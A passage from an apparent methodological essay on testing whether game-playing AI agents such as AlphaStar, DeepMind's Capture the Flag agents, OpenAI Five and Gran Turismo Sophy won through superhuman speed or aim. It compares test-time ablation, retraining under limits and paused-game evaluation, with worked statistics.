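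For enemy units outside the camera view, AlphaStar received only the owner, the position and the kind of unit displayed. For those inside, it also received facts that people have to remember or infer, including armour upgrades, the time until a unit could attack again, and units hidden behind others. Vinyals and colleagues argue that the agent did not seem to exploit its extra abilities to select and target, because it had learned from human play. They cite the opinion of TLO, a co-author. It would be more convincing to calculate what share of AlphaStar's orders went to units outside its camera view, which an auditor should be able to do from the logs.

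Coarse aim, faultless selection and a 370-millisecond wait have no common unit, so even with a complete set of such counts, an auditor can't add them up to find out whether the interface favoured the agent overall. Their effects could be measured in games won, but only if someone changes these features and lets the agent play again.

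## Taking the advantage away from a finished agent

To estimate w(m, d) − w(m′, d) by test-time ablation, the experimenter puts software between the trained agent and the game to slow the agent down or make its aim less accurate, then measures how much the agent's win rate falls. The method needs no new training, so anyone who can run the agent can try it.

### The procedure

The experimenter first freezes the agent's network and the opponent pool so that neither changes during the test. Human opponents make this difficult because they learn from game to game. The pool should include opponents that the agent beats only about half the time, because even a serious handicap barely changes the win rate against much weaker ones.

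The experimenter next chooses a single mechanical channel, such as latency or precision, and a series of handicaps to apply to it. One handicap should be zero, with the software running but adding nothing. If the win rate falls even then, the software itself is disturbing the agent. The others should bring the agent down to the human level and below it, because nobody knows that level exactly and the win rate may drop steeply just past it. A latency handicap also has to account for the agent's existing latency. An agent that responds in 250 milliseconds needs an extra 300, not 550, to match a person who responds in 550.

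At each dose, the limited and unlimited agents should play the same games, with the same map, opponent, starting positions and random seed (the number from which a game generates its chance events). Suppose, with invented numbers, that each version plays the same 400 games. Both win 240 of them, only the unlimited agent wins 80, only the limited agent wins 20, and both lose 60. The win rates are 80 and 65 per cent. The standard error of the difference is

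√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

where n is the number of pairs, b the number of games that only the unlimited agent wins and c the number that only the limited agent wins. Here it comes to 2.4 percentage points. With 400 unrelated games for each version it would be 3.1, and the experimenter would need about 70 per cent more games to get it down to 2.4.

Different seeds can produce the same game. When Shin and colleagues ran their scripted Doom player on 200 seeds, they got only 103 distinct games, because 98 of the seeds led to the same one. They counted each distinct game once when calculating their intervals, because treating all 200 as independent would have overstated the results' precision.

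The experimenter then plots the win rate against the dose and repeats the procedure for the other channels, first one at a time and then in combination. Combinations matter because an agent may make up for slow reactions with accurate aim, or for poor aim with fast reactions, so that its win rate drops substantially only when both are limited.

### What each limit really changes

To add latency, the software stores each observation and passes it to the agent k ticks later, where a tick is the game's smallest time step. The agent's action at tick t then comes from π(a | s_{t−k}), its policy applied to the game state k ticks earlier. Delaying the actions by k ticks instead produces the same lag between an event and the response. The delay must be a whole number of ticks, and rounding it can cause errors.

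Making the agent hold each action for several ticks is different from delaying its actions. An agent that chooses a new action every eight ticks acts on information that is zero to seven ticks old, and it can still respond at once to an event that happens just before it chooses. If the agent instead acts at every tick on a decision it made eight ticks earlier, it is always eight ticks late but can change its action at any tick. Shin and colleagues therefore applied the two limits to separate copies of their Doom program. Holding can also reduce precision, because a turn held four times as long goes four times as far.

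An action cap needs a rule for surplus actions. The software can discard whatever arrives after the agent has used up its allowance, discard actions at random throughout, or queue the surplus, which turns the cap into a delay. The damage from discarding an action depends on the interface. AlphaStar names the units and the destination in a single action, so discarding it only cancels that order. If an agent has to select units before giving an order, discarding the selection sends the order to whichever units were selected before. Some agents, including AlphaStar, also take their own earlier actions as input, so an experimenter who discards an action must decide whether that input should show what the agent ordered or what the game executed. If it shows what the agent ordered, the agent may proceed as though a building were under way when construction never started.

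Aim error can be added by randomly shifting the agent's target or by making some accurate shots fail to count. In a shooter, a shift mostly causes misses, and the agent can see that its aim is off and correct it. In StarCraft, the same shift may select a neighbouring unit, so the agent loses the order it intended and also gives a wrong one.

Sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action, are the best-known form of random disturbance. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) proposed them as a standard for Atari research and set ς, the probability of a repeat at each step, to 0.25. If the agent keeps requesting the same new action, the probability of exactly k repeats before it takes effect is ς^k(1 − ς), and the average delay is ς/(1 − ς) steps, or one third of a step. Atari games run at 60 steps a second, so this is less than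 6 milliseconds.

This is far too little to slow an agent to human reaction speed. An average delay of 200 milliseconds would require a ς of about 0.92. Even then, about 8 per cent of actions would take effect immediately, and one in twenty would take more than 600 milliseconds.

Machado and colleagues compare sticky actions with several alternatives. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off the edge. Under sticky actions, an agent can cancel a hop by sending an empty action before it reaches the edge, and the cancellation will probably work. With a random delay, the old hop continues until the delay runs out, whatever the agent sends. Replacing the agent's action with a random one is harsher still, because a single wrong hop can be fatal. Making each action last for a random number of steps leaves the agent with perfect reaction time whenever it acts,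 because each new action takes effect at once.

### AlphaStar under different caps

Vinyals and colleagues used a test-time ablation to check the action cap for the later version of AlphaStar. They tested the "supervised" agent, which had learned only by imitating human replays and ranked above 84 per cent of human players in online games. It played against itself under caps ranging from 0 to 200 per cent of their chosen limit, which was 22 non-duplicate actions in five seconds, and they plotted its probability of winning against the cap. The agent cannot win without acting, so the informative part of the curve is the point at which loosening the cap stops helping. They report that the 22-action limit did not affect the agent's performance.

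A copy of the agent is a good opponent for this test because the two are evenly matched, so a small handicap shows up in the win rate. But the choice of agent limits what the result shows. A program that imitates people will seldom try to act much faster than they do, and a cap it seldom reaches has little effect on its play. The curve therefore shows that the cap leaves enough room for human-style play. It doesn't show how much the final AlphaStar gained from speed, let alone how much the less restricted agents of December 2018 did. To measure the December agents' gain, someone would have to apply the later cap to them and replay their matches against a fixed pool of opponents. Vinyals and colleagues did not report such a test.

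AlphaStar in effect underwent a latency ablation, because its online games included a processing delay that was absent during training. Its online ratings already reflect any resulting loss in performance, but without matching games at zero delay, nobody can tell how large that loss was.

### Capture the Flag

DeepMind ran a more thorough test in Capture the Flag, using a modified version of the shooter Quake III Arena (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019, *Capture the Flag*). Each team tries to capture the other's flag by carrying it back to its own base. Shooting an opponent, called "tagging", sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agent, FTW ("For The Win"), received an 84-by-84-pixel image of the game 15 times a second. It trained with 29 others for about 450,000 games on randomly generated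 maps.

Forty people with experience of first-person games played with and against the agents. A team of two humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents. The researchers noticed that the agents were quick and accurate taggers, which might have been enough to explain the result. The technical account, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, gives these measurements:

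| Measure | FTW agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from an opponent's appearance to an attempted tag | 258 ms | 559 ms |
| Average time from an opponent's appearance to a successful tag | 233 ms | 627 ms |
| Tagging accuracy | 80% | 48% |
| Share of tags made from more than 5 map units away | 0.5% | 17% |

These times only approximate reaction time, because they also include turning towards the opponent and lining up the shot. Strong human players did not respond measurably faster than average ones. Humans could see and aim more finely than the agents and, as the last row shows, made many more of their tags at long range, so part of the difference in accuracy between 48 and 80 per cent may come from humans attempting harder shots.

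To test the effect of accuracy, the researchers made the game ignore some of the agents' tags at random, without changing the agents' network. The opponents were a pair of scripted bots at the middle of five skill levels. The agents won 100 per cent of their games against these bots at their normal accuracy of 80 per cent, and 90 per cent of their games when their accuracy was reduced to 40 per cent, which is below the human figure. With accuracy similar to a human's, they won more often than the human players did.

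The drop in win rate against the bots, at most ten percentage points, understates how much aim mattered. At human-like accuracy, the agents' average margin in flags was only comparable to that of the humans, so by this measure they were no longer superior. The bots were also too weak for the win rate to reflect the full effect of the lost accuracy. On the standard Elo scale, a 99 per cent win rate corresponds to a lead of about 800 points and a 90 per cent win rate to a lead of about 380. If the unimpaired agents would have won 99 per cent of a longer series, the loss of accuracy lowered their rating by more than 400 points. The same loss would reduce a 50 per cent win rate to about 8 per cent.

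The test of response time has a different weakness, because it slowed the agents' tagging but not their perception. The researchers made some of the agents' attempts to tag fail at random, so that a successful tag took longer on average. The fall in win rate mentioned earlier appeared when this average was 448 milliseconds, but not when it was 375. Humans took 627 milliseconds by the same measure, so the test stopped well short of the human level. Blocking more than 90 per cent of the attempts did not slow the agents any further. The agents could also still follow their opponents while the trigger failed. The result is good evidence that the agents could do well with a slow trigger, but much weaker evidence about how they would do with slow perception.

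Jaderberg and colleagues dealt with slow perception by training further agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, a lag comparable to the reaction times reported for people who play video games. If these agents then needed the same 258 milliseconds to attempt a tag, their total would be about 525, close to the human average of 559. People still seldom beat them:

| Human players | Win rate against the delayed agents |
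|---|---|
| Testers looking for weaknesses to exploit | 30% |
| Strong players | 21% |
| Intermediate players | 12% |

The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as the humans did, but captured, picked up and recovered flags more often. They had trained with the delay, so this is not a test-time ablation, but it is still the best evidence in the study that the agents did not owe their wins to reaction time. After twelve hours of practice against the original agents, two professional games testers had won 25 per cent of their games and drawn 6 per cent. That is close to the 30 per cent in the table, though the two sets of games may not have been played under the same conditions. The evidence that the agents did not owe their wins to precision is weaker, because Jaderberg and colleagues mention no limit on the delayed agents' accuracy.

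The same two testers also learned to beat the original agents on one fixed, complicated map, despite the agents' quick reactions. They spent six hours studying the routes the agents preferred and drawing their own maps, then won consistently by avoiding those routes and coordinating their captures. When the map changed every game, they could no longer find a winning plan.

### Lost speed or confusion?

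Test-time ablation is seriously flawed because the agent never learned to play under the limit. An agent trained without delay may turn until a target is in the centre of its view, then stop. If it turns at 100 degrees a second and the experimenter adds a delay of 200 milliseconds, it will have turned 20 degrees too far by the time it sees the target in the centre. It turns back, overshoots again, and may swing from side to side without firing. A person with the same delay has learned to stop early. The agent's win rate falls partly because it reacts more slowly and partly because its habits suit play without the delay.

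The agent may also lack information it would need under a delay. The agents in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reacted within 33 milliseconds and chose each action from the current game state alone. To train versions with a delay of k frames, the researchers had to supply the last k + 1 frames and the agent's actions during them. An agent without this record can't tell which of its commands have yet to take effect. If someone delays it after training, it may repeat an attack it has already chosen.

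These errors compound, because each one takes the agent further from the situations it was trained on. This mismatch between training and use is called "covariate shift". Shin and colleagues consider it a likely reason for their Doom program's worse decisions, because the program's own mistakes led it into situations that its teacher's games did not contain.

The measured fall in win rate is still correct for this agent, but it usually overstates the value of speed. The Capture the Flag paper therefore describes its results for impaired agents as a lower bound on what the agents could achieve.

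In an extreme case from Atari research, Machado and colleagues tested the Brute, a program that looks for the best sequence of moves it can find and replays it. With sticky actions, its score in the game Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308. Over five games, it kept between 0 and 38 per cent of its original score, while DQN, a neural-network agent that responds to what is on the screen, kept between 89 and 102 per cent. An average delay of 6 milliseconds can't explain a fall of more than 95 per cent; the Brute failed because the game no longer repeated itself exactly. Both programs had trained with sticky actions, but Machado and colleagues also reproduce an earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, in which agents that had memorised their moves did much worse under several kinds of mild randomness. Agents trained with some randomness did worse than the memorisers in the unchanged games but coped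 better with the disturbances.

The shape of the curve gives a first indication of whether an agent is slow or confused. If the win rate collapses at a delay of one or two frames, which no human player would notice, confusion is the more likely cause. A gradual decline fits lost speed better. A sudden fall at a longer delay could have either cause, because games contain real deadlines. In Super Smash Bros. Melee, many of Captain Falcon's attacks take about 250 milliseconds to become active. An opponent whose reaction time rises just past that can no longer avoid them, however well it has adapted to the delay. The experimenter should therefore check whether the fall coincides with such a deadline.

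Replays from the smallest doses give more direct evidence. Swinging past a target, repeating an order that is already under way and running into a wall are signs of confusion, and the experimenter can count them per minute at each dose. Finding less obvious mistakes requires a reference player whose choices can be compared with the agent's in the same situations. Shin and colleagues compared their program with their scripted teacher. In situations the original program reached in its own play, it chose a different action from the teacher 22.7 per cent of the time. After they retrained it on situations of this kind, it did so 14.9 per cent of the time. An experimenter could measure disagreement in the same way with and without an added delay. If disagreement rises sharply with the delay, the agent is choosing worse as well as acting later.

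A further check is to degrade the agent's decisions and leave its execution intact. In StarCraft, researchers could replace some of the agent's choices of what to build with random legal ones while it still controls its units at full speed. This also puts the agent in unfamiliar situations. If it loses few games this way but many under a delay, the delay probably hurts by slowing it down. If it loses many games in both tests, it may be unable to handle any disturbance, so its losses under the delay are poor evidence about speed.

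The two disturbances are hard to make equally large because a delay in milliseconds and a share of random building choices have no common unit. One rough solution is to match them by how often the agent's executed action differs from the one it would have taken undisturbed. Even a well-matched comparison won't show how many games the agent lost to confusion alone. To find that number, the experimenter has to retrain the agent under the limit and see how many of the lost games it wins back.

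## Retraining the agent under the limit

An agent that trains under a limit can learn habits that suit that limit. An agent trained with a delay, for example, loses reward when it turns past a target, so it can learn to stop turning early. Such anticipation also helps against opponents, since a player who can't react to an attack in time can still step back when an attack becomes likely.

Retraining can also change the agent's plans. An agent that rescues damaged units at the last instant can attack with a small army without losing many units. With slower reactions, it would lose more units in the same attack, so it might learn to wait for reinforcements.

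An agent retrained under an action cap can learn which actions to leave out. *At Human Speed* notes that an agent acting on every second frame of a fighting game issues 1,800 actions a minute, while top StarCraft professionals rarely exceed 400. People evidently manage with far fewer actions, so a capped agent may lose little strength. The paper also suggests that an agent free to do nothing might learn better, because training would divide the credit for a win among fewer actions.

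### The cost of a second agent

Test-time ablation requires only playing games with an agent that is already trained. Each AlphaStar agent ran on a single consumer graphics card when it played online, but Vinyals and colleagues trained twelve agents for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised chips. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the training of OpenAI Five at 770 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations a second. They considered it prohibitively expensive to compare even four variants at that scale, and retraining an agent under one limit at four levels would require such a comparison.

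Retraining an existing agent takes less time than training a new one. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee* (Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum, 2017) reports that a network trained to play one character needed 2 to 13 hours to learn another, compared with 26 to 53 hours from scratch. But a retrained agent may never become as strong as one trained from scratch. OpenAI Five trained for ten months through more than twenty changes to the game and its own network. Berner and colleagues then trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final versions of both. Rerun used about a fifth of the computation and won over 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

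If the researchers had also slowed Rerun's reactions, a careless reader might have concluded that slow reactions make an agent stronger. The experimenter therefore needs to compare the restricted agent with an unrestricted control trained in the same way, from the same starting point and for the same time.

Luck also affects the result, because each agent starts training from random numbers and learns from games with random events. Berner and colleagues ran the same small-scale training four times and found that the agents' ratings varied by about 2 points on TrueSkill. On that scale, a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80 per cent of games, and a lead of 2 points means winning about 58 per cent. A restricted and an unrestricted agent could easily differ by 2 points even if the limit had no effect, so each condition needs several runs.

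Tuning adds to the cost of retraining. Researchers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the network, by trying out values, and settings that work well for a fast agent may work badly for a slow one. Berner and colleagues didn't tune the learning rate separately for each batch size (the amount of data in each update) they compared, because of the cost. In a study of mechanical limits, skipping separate tuning would favour whichever agent the settings were chosen for.

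Even if the experimenter can afford to retrain the agent under the limit, the result is a different agent. It may use different openings, build different units and lose to different opponents. Its win rate is evidence of what an agent can achieve under the limit, but only indirect evidence of why the original agent won.

### AlphaStar under tighter and looser caps

To make retraining practical, Vinyals and colleagues tested action caps on one map, Kairos Junction, and only in games of Protoss against Protoss. They also left exploiters out of the training league and stopped reinforcement learning after 10^10 steps. At their reported training speed of 50,000 steps per second for each agent, this takes a little over two days, roughly a twentieth of the full run.

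Each rating came from 11,000 games against a fixed set of test agents. The set contained agents that followed 17 hand-picked strategies, and the first 20 main agents and first 20 league exploiters from the full Protoss training. These early main agents and exploiters were weaker than later ones. Zero on the scale was the rating of a program that never acts.

| Cap, relative to AlphaStar's | Approximate actions per five seconds | Elo | Difference from the normal cap |
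|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | −1,540 |
| 10% | 2 | 1,145 | −395 |
| 25% | 5 to 6 | 1,419 | −121 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 | −4 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 | 0 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 | −129 |
| No cap | Unlimited | 1,392 | −148 |

Halving the cap made no measurable difference, since chance could produce a gap of 4 points even over 11,000 games. Tighter caps made the agent weaker and, more surprisingly, so did looser ones. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that an agent allowed more actions may put more effort into refining its micro-tactics and less into learning diverse strategies.

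The win rates implied by these rating differences depend on the formula. A lead of 148 points means winning 59 per cent of games under the formula printed in the paper and 70 per cent under the standard Elo formula. The standard formula may be more accurate. The same set of experiments rates an agent trained only on human replays at 936 and the game's built-in "elite" bot at 603, a gap that implies a win rate of 70 per cent under the printed formula and 87 per cent under the standard one. Supervised agents with AlphaStar's normal interface did win 87 per cent of their games against the bot, but one pairing is weak evidence about the whole scale.

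Having more actions can't directly explain the losses under looser caps, because an agent without a cap can always act as if it had one. The best uncapped agent must therefore be at least as strong as the best capped agent against the same opponents. The uncapped agent was weaker because training didn't find the best play available to it. The micro-tactics explanation fits this, especially with such a short training run, but there are other possible explanations. The researchers may have tuned their settings for 22 actions, or the training penalty for departing from human habits may have kept the agent from making good use of the extra actions. Luck in training could also explain the result. The 11,000 games measure how strong each trained agent is, but not how much the results would vary if training were repeated, and the published caption mentions no repeats.

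Longer training would help decide between these explanations. If the uncapped agent caught up after ten times as many steps, the problem was probably divided effort. A researcher could also count how many kinds of army each agent builds, since the divided-effort explanation predicts less variety under looser caps.

If training without a cap can fall more than 100 points short of the available strength, some of the 121 points lost at a quarter of the normal cap may also be a training failure. The 395-point fall at a tenth of the cap is harder to explain this way. Even so, the agent at that cap, with about two actions every five seconds, was rated above the supervised agent's 936, although the supervised agent presumably had the normal allowance. In this setting, what an agent learned through reinforcement therefore mattered more than a large difference in action rate, though part of what it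 learned was how to play on one map against one race.

Being allowed to act more than 22 times in five seconds did not make agents trained like these stronger. This doesn't settle the argument about the December 2018 matches, because the agents that beat TLO and MaNa trained under other conditions, saw the whole map without a camera, and played against people, whose weaknesses may differ from those of the test agents.

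Vinyals and colleagues tested the camera separately. A supervised agent that had to use it won 87 per cent of its games against the elite bot, and one without it won 96 per cent. On the standard Elo scale that is a difference of about 220 points, so the camera was a substantial handicap. But both agents had only imitated human replays, and neither went through reinforcement learning, where an agent could learn when to move the camera. The bot was also much weaker than the opponents AlphaStar later faced. The comparison therefore doesn't establish how much playing without the camera helped the finished agents beat professionals.

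### Learning to play through a delay

A delay is harder for an agent to adapt to than a cap. *At Human Speed* describes agents trained with a queue between them and the game. Each new action joined the back of the queue, and the game executed the action at the front. The agents also received the contents of the queue as input.

Agents trained with a delay still did badly. In six Atari games with delays of up to 333 milliseconds, scores fell as the delay grew, although the results for Ms. Pacman were slightly mixed. In Super Smash Bros. Melee, agents that trained for a day against the game's own AI learned more slowly and finished with lower rewards when the delay was longer.

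According to the paper, the difficulty arises because the agent doesn't know what situation it will be in when its action takes effect. A character in Melee has more than 300 animation states, such as jumping, rolling or recovering from a blow, and the right move depends on which one it is in. Knowing the queue helps in principle, but it multiplies the number of situations the agent has to tell apart by |A|^d, where |A| is the number of possible actions and d is the length of the queue. With the 54 actions of the 2017 Melee agents and a queue of six, the factor is about 25 billion.

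Firoiu and colleagues had already met the problem in 2017. Their agents stayed fairly strong with delays of two or four frames but became much weaker at around six to ten. They suspected that the handicap was only part of the reason, because a delay also puts more time between an action and its reward, which makes it harder for the training algorithm to credit the right action. If so, some of the measured loss came from the difficulty of learning with a delay rather than playing with one.

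The 2018 work changed both the agent and its training. A second network learned to predict the next state of the game from the current state and the next action in the queue. Repeating the prediction once for every queued action gave an estimate of the state in which the new action would take effect:

s₀ = the current state, and sᵢ₊₁ = P(sᵢ, aᵢ)

P is the prediction network, and a₀, a₁, … are the queued actions in order. The agent chose its move based on the last predicted state. When evaluating an action, the training algorithm ignored rewards that arrived before the action could have taken effect.

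Against the game's own AI, which is easy to exploit, prediction made agents slightly worse. When agents with the same delay trained against one another, the one that predicted up to the moment of execution did much better than those that predicted halfway or not at all. The researchers then arranged games against Professor Pro, at the time the top player in Britain and 41st in the world. The agents he played acted on every second frame.

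| Delay | Prediction | Days of training | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | None | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 200 ms | Full | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 233 ms | Full | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The human games alone are weak evidence that prediction helps. If the two agents with a 200-millisecond delay had been equally strong, the predicting agent would still have taken all three wins about 15 per cent of the time. But the training matches also suggest that prediction helps. Someone who had retrained only the agent without prediction would have blamed the delay for losses that a better design could avoid.

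Prediction takes computing time, which limits the number of steps the agent can predict. With nine prediction steps, the agent could no longer keep up with the game and so could not play people.

The earlier Melee agents, which reacted in 33 milliseconds, scored 65 knockouts to the professionals' 36 against ten ranked players in the published results. The agents with human-like delays lost ten of their fifteen games to Professor Pro, even with prediction. This suggests that fast reactions contributed a good deal to the earlier success, but the size of that contribution can't be calculated from the two records because the opponents, the training and the way of counting all differed.

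### Reaction time in Dota 2 and Gran Turismo

In June 2018, Greg Brockman of OpenAI calculated that OpenAI Five's reaction time averaged 82.5 milliseconds, according to The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018). OpenAI raised the reaction time to 200 milliseconds before a public match that August. The company reported no evidence that OpenAI Five played differently afterward, and attributed the system's strength more to teamwork and coordination than to reflexes.

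The claim is plausible, but comparing win rates at the two settings would be stronger evidence than not noticing a change. The public results can't be used for that comparison because the rules changed too. In June both sides used the same heroes, the characters that players control, whereas in August they chose their own.

In the final version, the agent observed every fourth frame, and the game ran for four more frames while the network computed its response. The agent therefore responded to an unexpected event after five to eight frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217. This brought its reaction time closer to a human's and saved computing time. Berner and colleagues compare it with a human reaction time of 250 milliseconds in controlled experiments, though they think people probably react more slowly during a Dota game.

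Later matches offer somewhat better evidence. OpenAI (2018) reported that Five won the August match, two games to one, against a team in the top 0.05 per cent of players. Later that month it lost two games to professionals at The International, Dota's annual championship. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0. OpenAI attributes the improvement to eight times as much training computation. The agent's reaction time stayed at around 200 milliseconds, so faster reactions can't explain the improvement. But it may have learned to execute more precisely as well as to make better decisions.

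*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) presented Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony's agent for the racing game Gran Turismo. *Sony ai gran turismo driving gt sophy nature paper*, an article that quotes the study, gives Sophy's normal reaction time as 23 to 30 milliseconds, compared with an estimated 200 to 250 for professional athletes. The researchers also trained versions with reactions delayed to 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, and all three achieved a lap time faster than any human's. In any case, Sophy acted only ten times a second, whereas a human's input could in theory change sixty times a second.

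Driving is more predictable than fighting. A car at 200 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres in 250 milliseconds, so a driver with that delay will turn 14 metres too late if they wait to see the corner. But the corner is always in the same place, so a driver who has learned the track can begin turning 14 metres earlier. An opponent in Melee may do something different each time. This probably explains why retraining coped so well with delay in the driving game and so poorly in Melee. The driving test also measured lap times, not race wins, and racing against other cars may depend more on reaction speed.

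Later Gran Turismo research restricts what the agent sees. Sophy received information that no driver has, such as exact positions on the track. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) describes an agent that drives from images, and compares it with a version of Sophy retrained with the same settings, rewards and steering controls. A retraining study needs a matched comparison like this. The paper treats Sophy's results as an upper bound, which is reasonable if both agents train well, although AlphaStar's uncapped agent shows that more freedom does not guarantee better results. The researchers also report excluding one training run of a variant that learned nothing meaningful. Excluding failed runs is defensible when the question is how strong an agent can become, provided that the paper discloses them.

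*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) extends the idea to races against other cars. Its agent drives using only onboard sensors and the view from its own car. The researchers compared it with a human expert, a human champion and Sophy over four laps, and measured its lead over the best opponent and its time in contact with other cars. A race is a harder test than a lap because the other cars move. Races are also slow to repeat because this version of Gran Turismo runs only in real time, even for training.

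### How much adaptation wins back

When an agent retrains under a limit, its old policy is still available to it. It could learn nothing new and play exactly as the frozen agent does under the same limit. If d is the frozen policy, m′ the limited execution and d* the best policy for m′, then

w(m′, d*) ≥ w(m′, d)

A successfully retrained agent should therefore do at least as well as the original agent with the limit applied only at test time. If it does clearly worse, the training failed, and the result is not evidence that the limit is severe.

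This holds only if the new network has enough inputs and memory to reproduce the old policy and both agents play the same opponent pool. An agent that trains by self-play learns to beat its training opponents, which have the same limit, so it may improve against them but get worse against the pool. A practical safeguard is to start from the frozen agent, test saved versions on separate opponents during training, and keep the old policy if none of them is better.

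Suppose an agent wins 80 per cent of its games without a limit. Under the limit, the frozen agent wins 35 per cent and a retrained agent wins 65 per cent. The limit lowers the frozen agent's win rate by 80 − 35 = 45 percentage points. Retraining recovers 65 − 35 = 30 of those points, and the other 80 − 65 = 15 remain lost.

The 15-point gap between the unrestricted agent's 80 per cent and the retrained agent's 65 per cent depends on how well each was trained. Better training might raise the 65, so the gap may overstate the loss that the limit makes unavoidable, but better training might also raise the 80. If the retrained agent had an extra month to learn, the unrestricted agent should have one too. If that month raises the unrestricted agent to 86 per cent, the gap grows to 21 points. Win rates also vary by chance between training runs. If three retrained agents win 58, 65 and 72 per cent,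 their average is still 65, but its standard error is about 4 points, not counting variation among the unrestricted agents.

The 30 recovered points also can't be read simply as the part of the fall that confusion caused. Some may come from repairing old habits, by stopping a turn early or no longer repeating orders, and others from new plans that the original agent never used. AlphaStar's network can take a summary of a strategy as input, including the first 20 units and buildings, which suggests a way to separate the two. An experimenter could retrain one agent with that summary fixed to the original agent's choices and another that is free to choose. If both recovered about 30 points, most of the recovery would have come from handling the delay better within the same broad strategy.

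Testing the retrained agent without the limit would add a fourth number, which matters when a strategy's value depends on speed. The three numbers here are enough to show what can be learned from each design.

| Question | Test-time ablation | Retraining under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| How many more games would this agent lose if someone slowed it now? | Measures this directly | Cannot answer, because it tests a new agent |
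| Did this agent's past wins depend on its speed? | Gives evidence, but confusion may exaggerate the effect | Gives only indirect evidence |
| Can an agent play well at human speed? | Yes, if the frozen agent still wins; a loss settles nothing | Yes, if the new agent wins; a loss may mean that training failed |
| How much of the fall can learning undo? | Supplies the frozen agent's win rate | Supplies the adapted agent's win rate; the answer needs both |
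| Does permission to act faster lead to a stronger agent? | Cannot answer, because nothing learns | Yes or no, after equal training at several caps with repeated runs |

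## Changing timing and decisions one at a time

Test-time ablation and retraining can both change an agent's decisions as well as its execution, so neither shows how many games the agent lost through slower execution alone. Controlling when each decision takes effect can remove much of this uncertainty, because the experimenter can then change either the speed or the decisions while holding the other fixed.

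### Pausing the game while the agent thinks

The easiest way to control timing is to pause the game while the agent chooses a move. Researchers often do this when they test language models as players, because these models can take several seconds per move. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) describes the usual loop. Software pauses the game, captures the screen and sends the image to a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text. The model also receives the rules, the available actions and a record of the last five steps. It outputs one action, such as "left", and the software resumes the game and presses the key.

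*GameWorld*, which has 34 browser games and 170 tasks, pauses the game by default while a model thinks, because in a running game a slow model faces a harder situation by the time it acts. With the pause, a model that thinks for six seconds faces the same situation as one that thinks for two. If the models' decision policies are d₁ and d₂, and m′ is a level of execution at which thinking takes no game time, then comparing the models estimates w(m′, d₁) − w(m′, d₂), where w measures task progress instead of wins.

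Pausing removes latency, but a model still has to click in the right place and press keys at the right moment. In *GameWorld*, each action usually lasts a fixed 200 to 500 milliseconds, which limits how precisely a model can time its inputs. The models made less progress in the simplest group of games, which need little planning, than in reasoning games such as 2048 and Minesweeper. One of the simplest games is Stack, in which the player drops moving blocks onto a tower. A model may pick the right spot for a block and still drop it late, so a paused score measures both decisions and precision.

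It also leaves out whatever the agent would lose by being slow. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) describes matches between language models in the fighting game Street Fighter, which kept running while the models generated their responses. Agents that responded 20 per cent faster consistently beat slower ones. The game has limited strategic depth, and small models could choose effective moves if they answered in time. Pausing the game might reverse the models' ranking. The real-time results can't show which model chose better moves, partly because the researchers gave the smallest models extra worked examples in their prompts. Replaying the same pairings with the game paused and the same prompts for every model could show this.

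Subtracting an agent's real-time score from its paused score should show how much its slowness lowers its score, but published pairs of scores are hard to compare. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on ten games, mostly from the 1990s, and measured how much of each game they completed. The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 0.48 per cent in real time. In a paused version called VideoGameBench Lite, the best score was 1.6 per cent.

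The score's apparent tripling may only reflect a change in which games were averaged, although Shin and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that models do better when the game pauses. In real time, each of the two models reached a single checkpoint, in Kirby's Dream Land, worth 4.8 per cent of that game, or 0.48 per cent averaged over ten games. The Lite test set has only three games, including Kirby's Dream Land, and 4.8 per cent averaged over three games is exactly 1.6, so the models may have got no further with the clock stopped. Scores so close to zero are also a poor measure of the effect of latency, because slowness can barely lower the score of an agent that can't get past the opening of a game.

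*GameWorld* reports scores in both modes for two sizes of the model Qwen3-VL. Each size played through two interfaces. In one it issued mouse and keyboard commands, and in the other it named game actions such as "jump", which software turned into key presses. The paused scores are averages over ten runs of the whole benchmark.

| Model and interface | Progress, paused | Progress, real time | Seconds per action, real time |
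|---|---|---|---|
| 235B, mouse and keyboard | 30.4% | 33.2% | 6.2 |
| 30B, mouse and keyboard | 30.9% | 33.0% | 2.4 |
| 235B, named actions | 30.1% | 34.0% | 6.4 |
| 30B, named actions | 30.7% | 32.9% | 3.4 |

All four did slightly better in real time, although slowness is unlikely to have improved their play. The cause is probably the limit of 100 actions per task. If the game pauses while the model thinks, 100 actions at 200 to 500 milliseconds each give it 20 to 50 seconds of play, whereas a model that takes 6.2 seconds per action in real time gets more than ten minutes. The benchmark also restarts a lost game and keeps the best progress from any attempt, so a longer session gives the model more chances to score well. A fairer comparison would allow the same amount of game time in both modes. The slow model would then get fewer actions in real time, which is part of the disadvantage of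 being slow.

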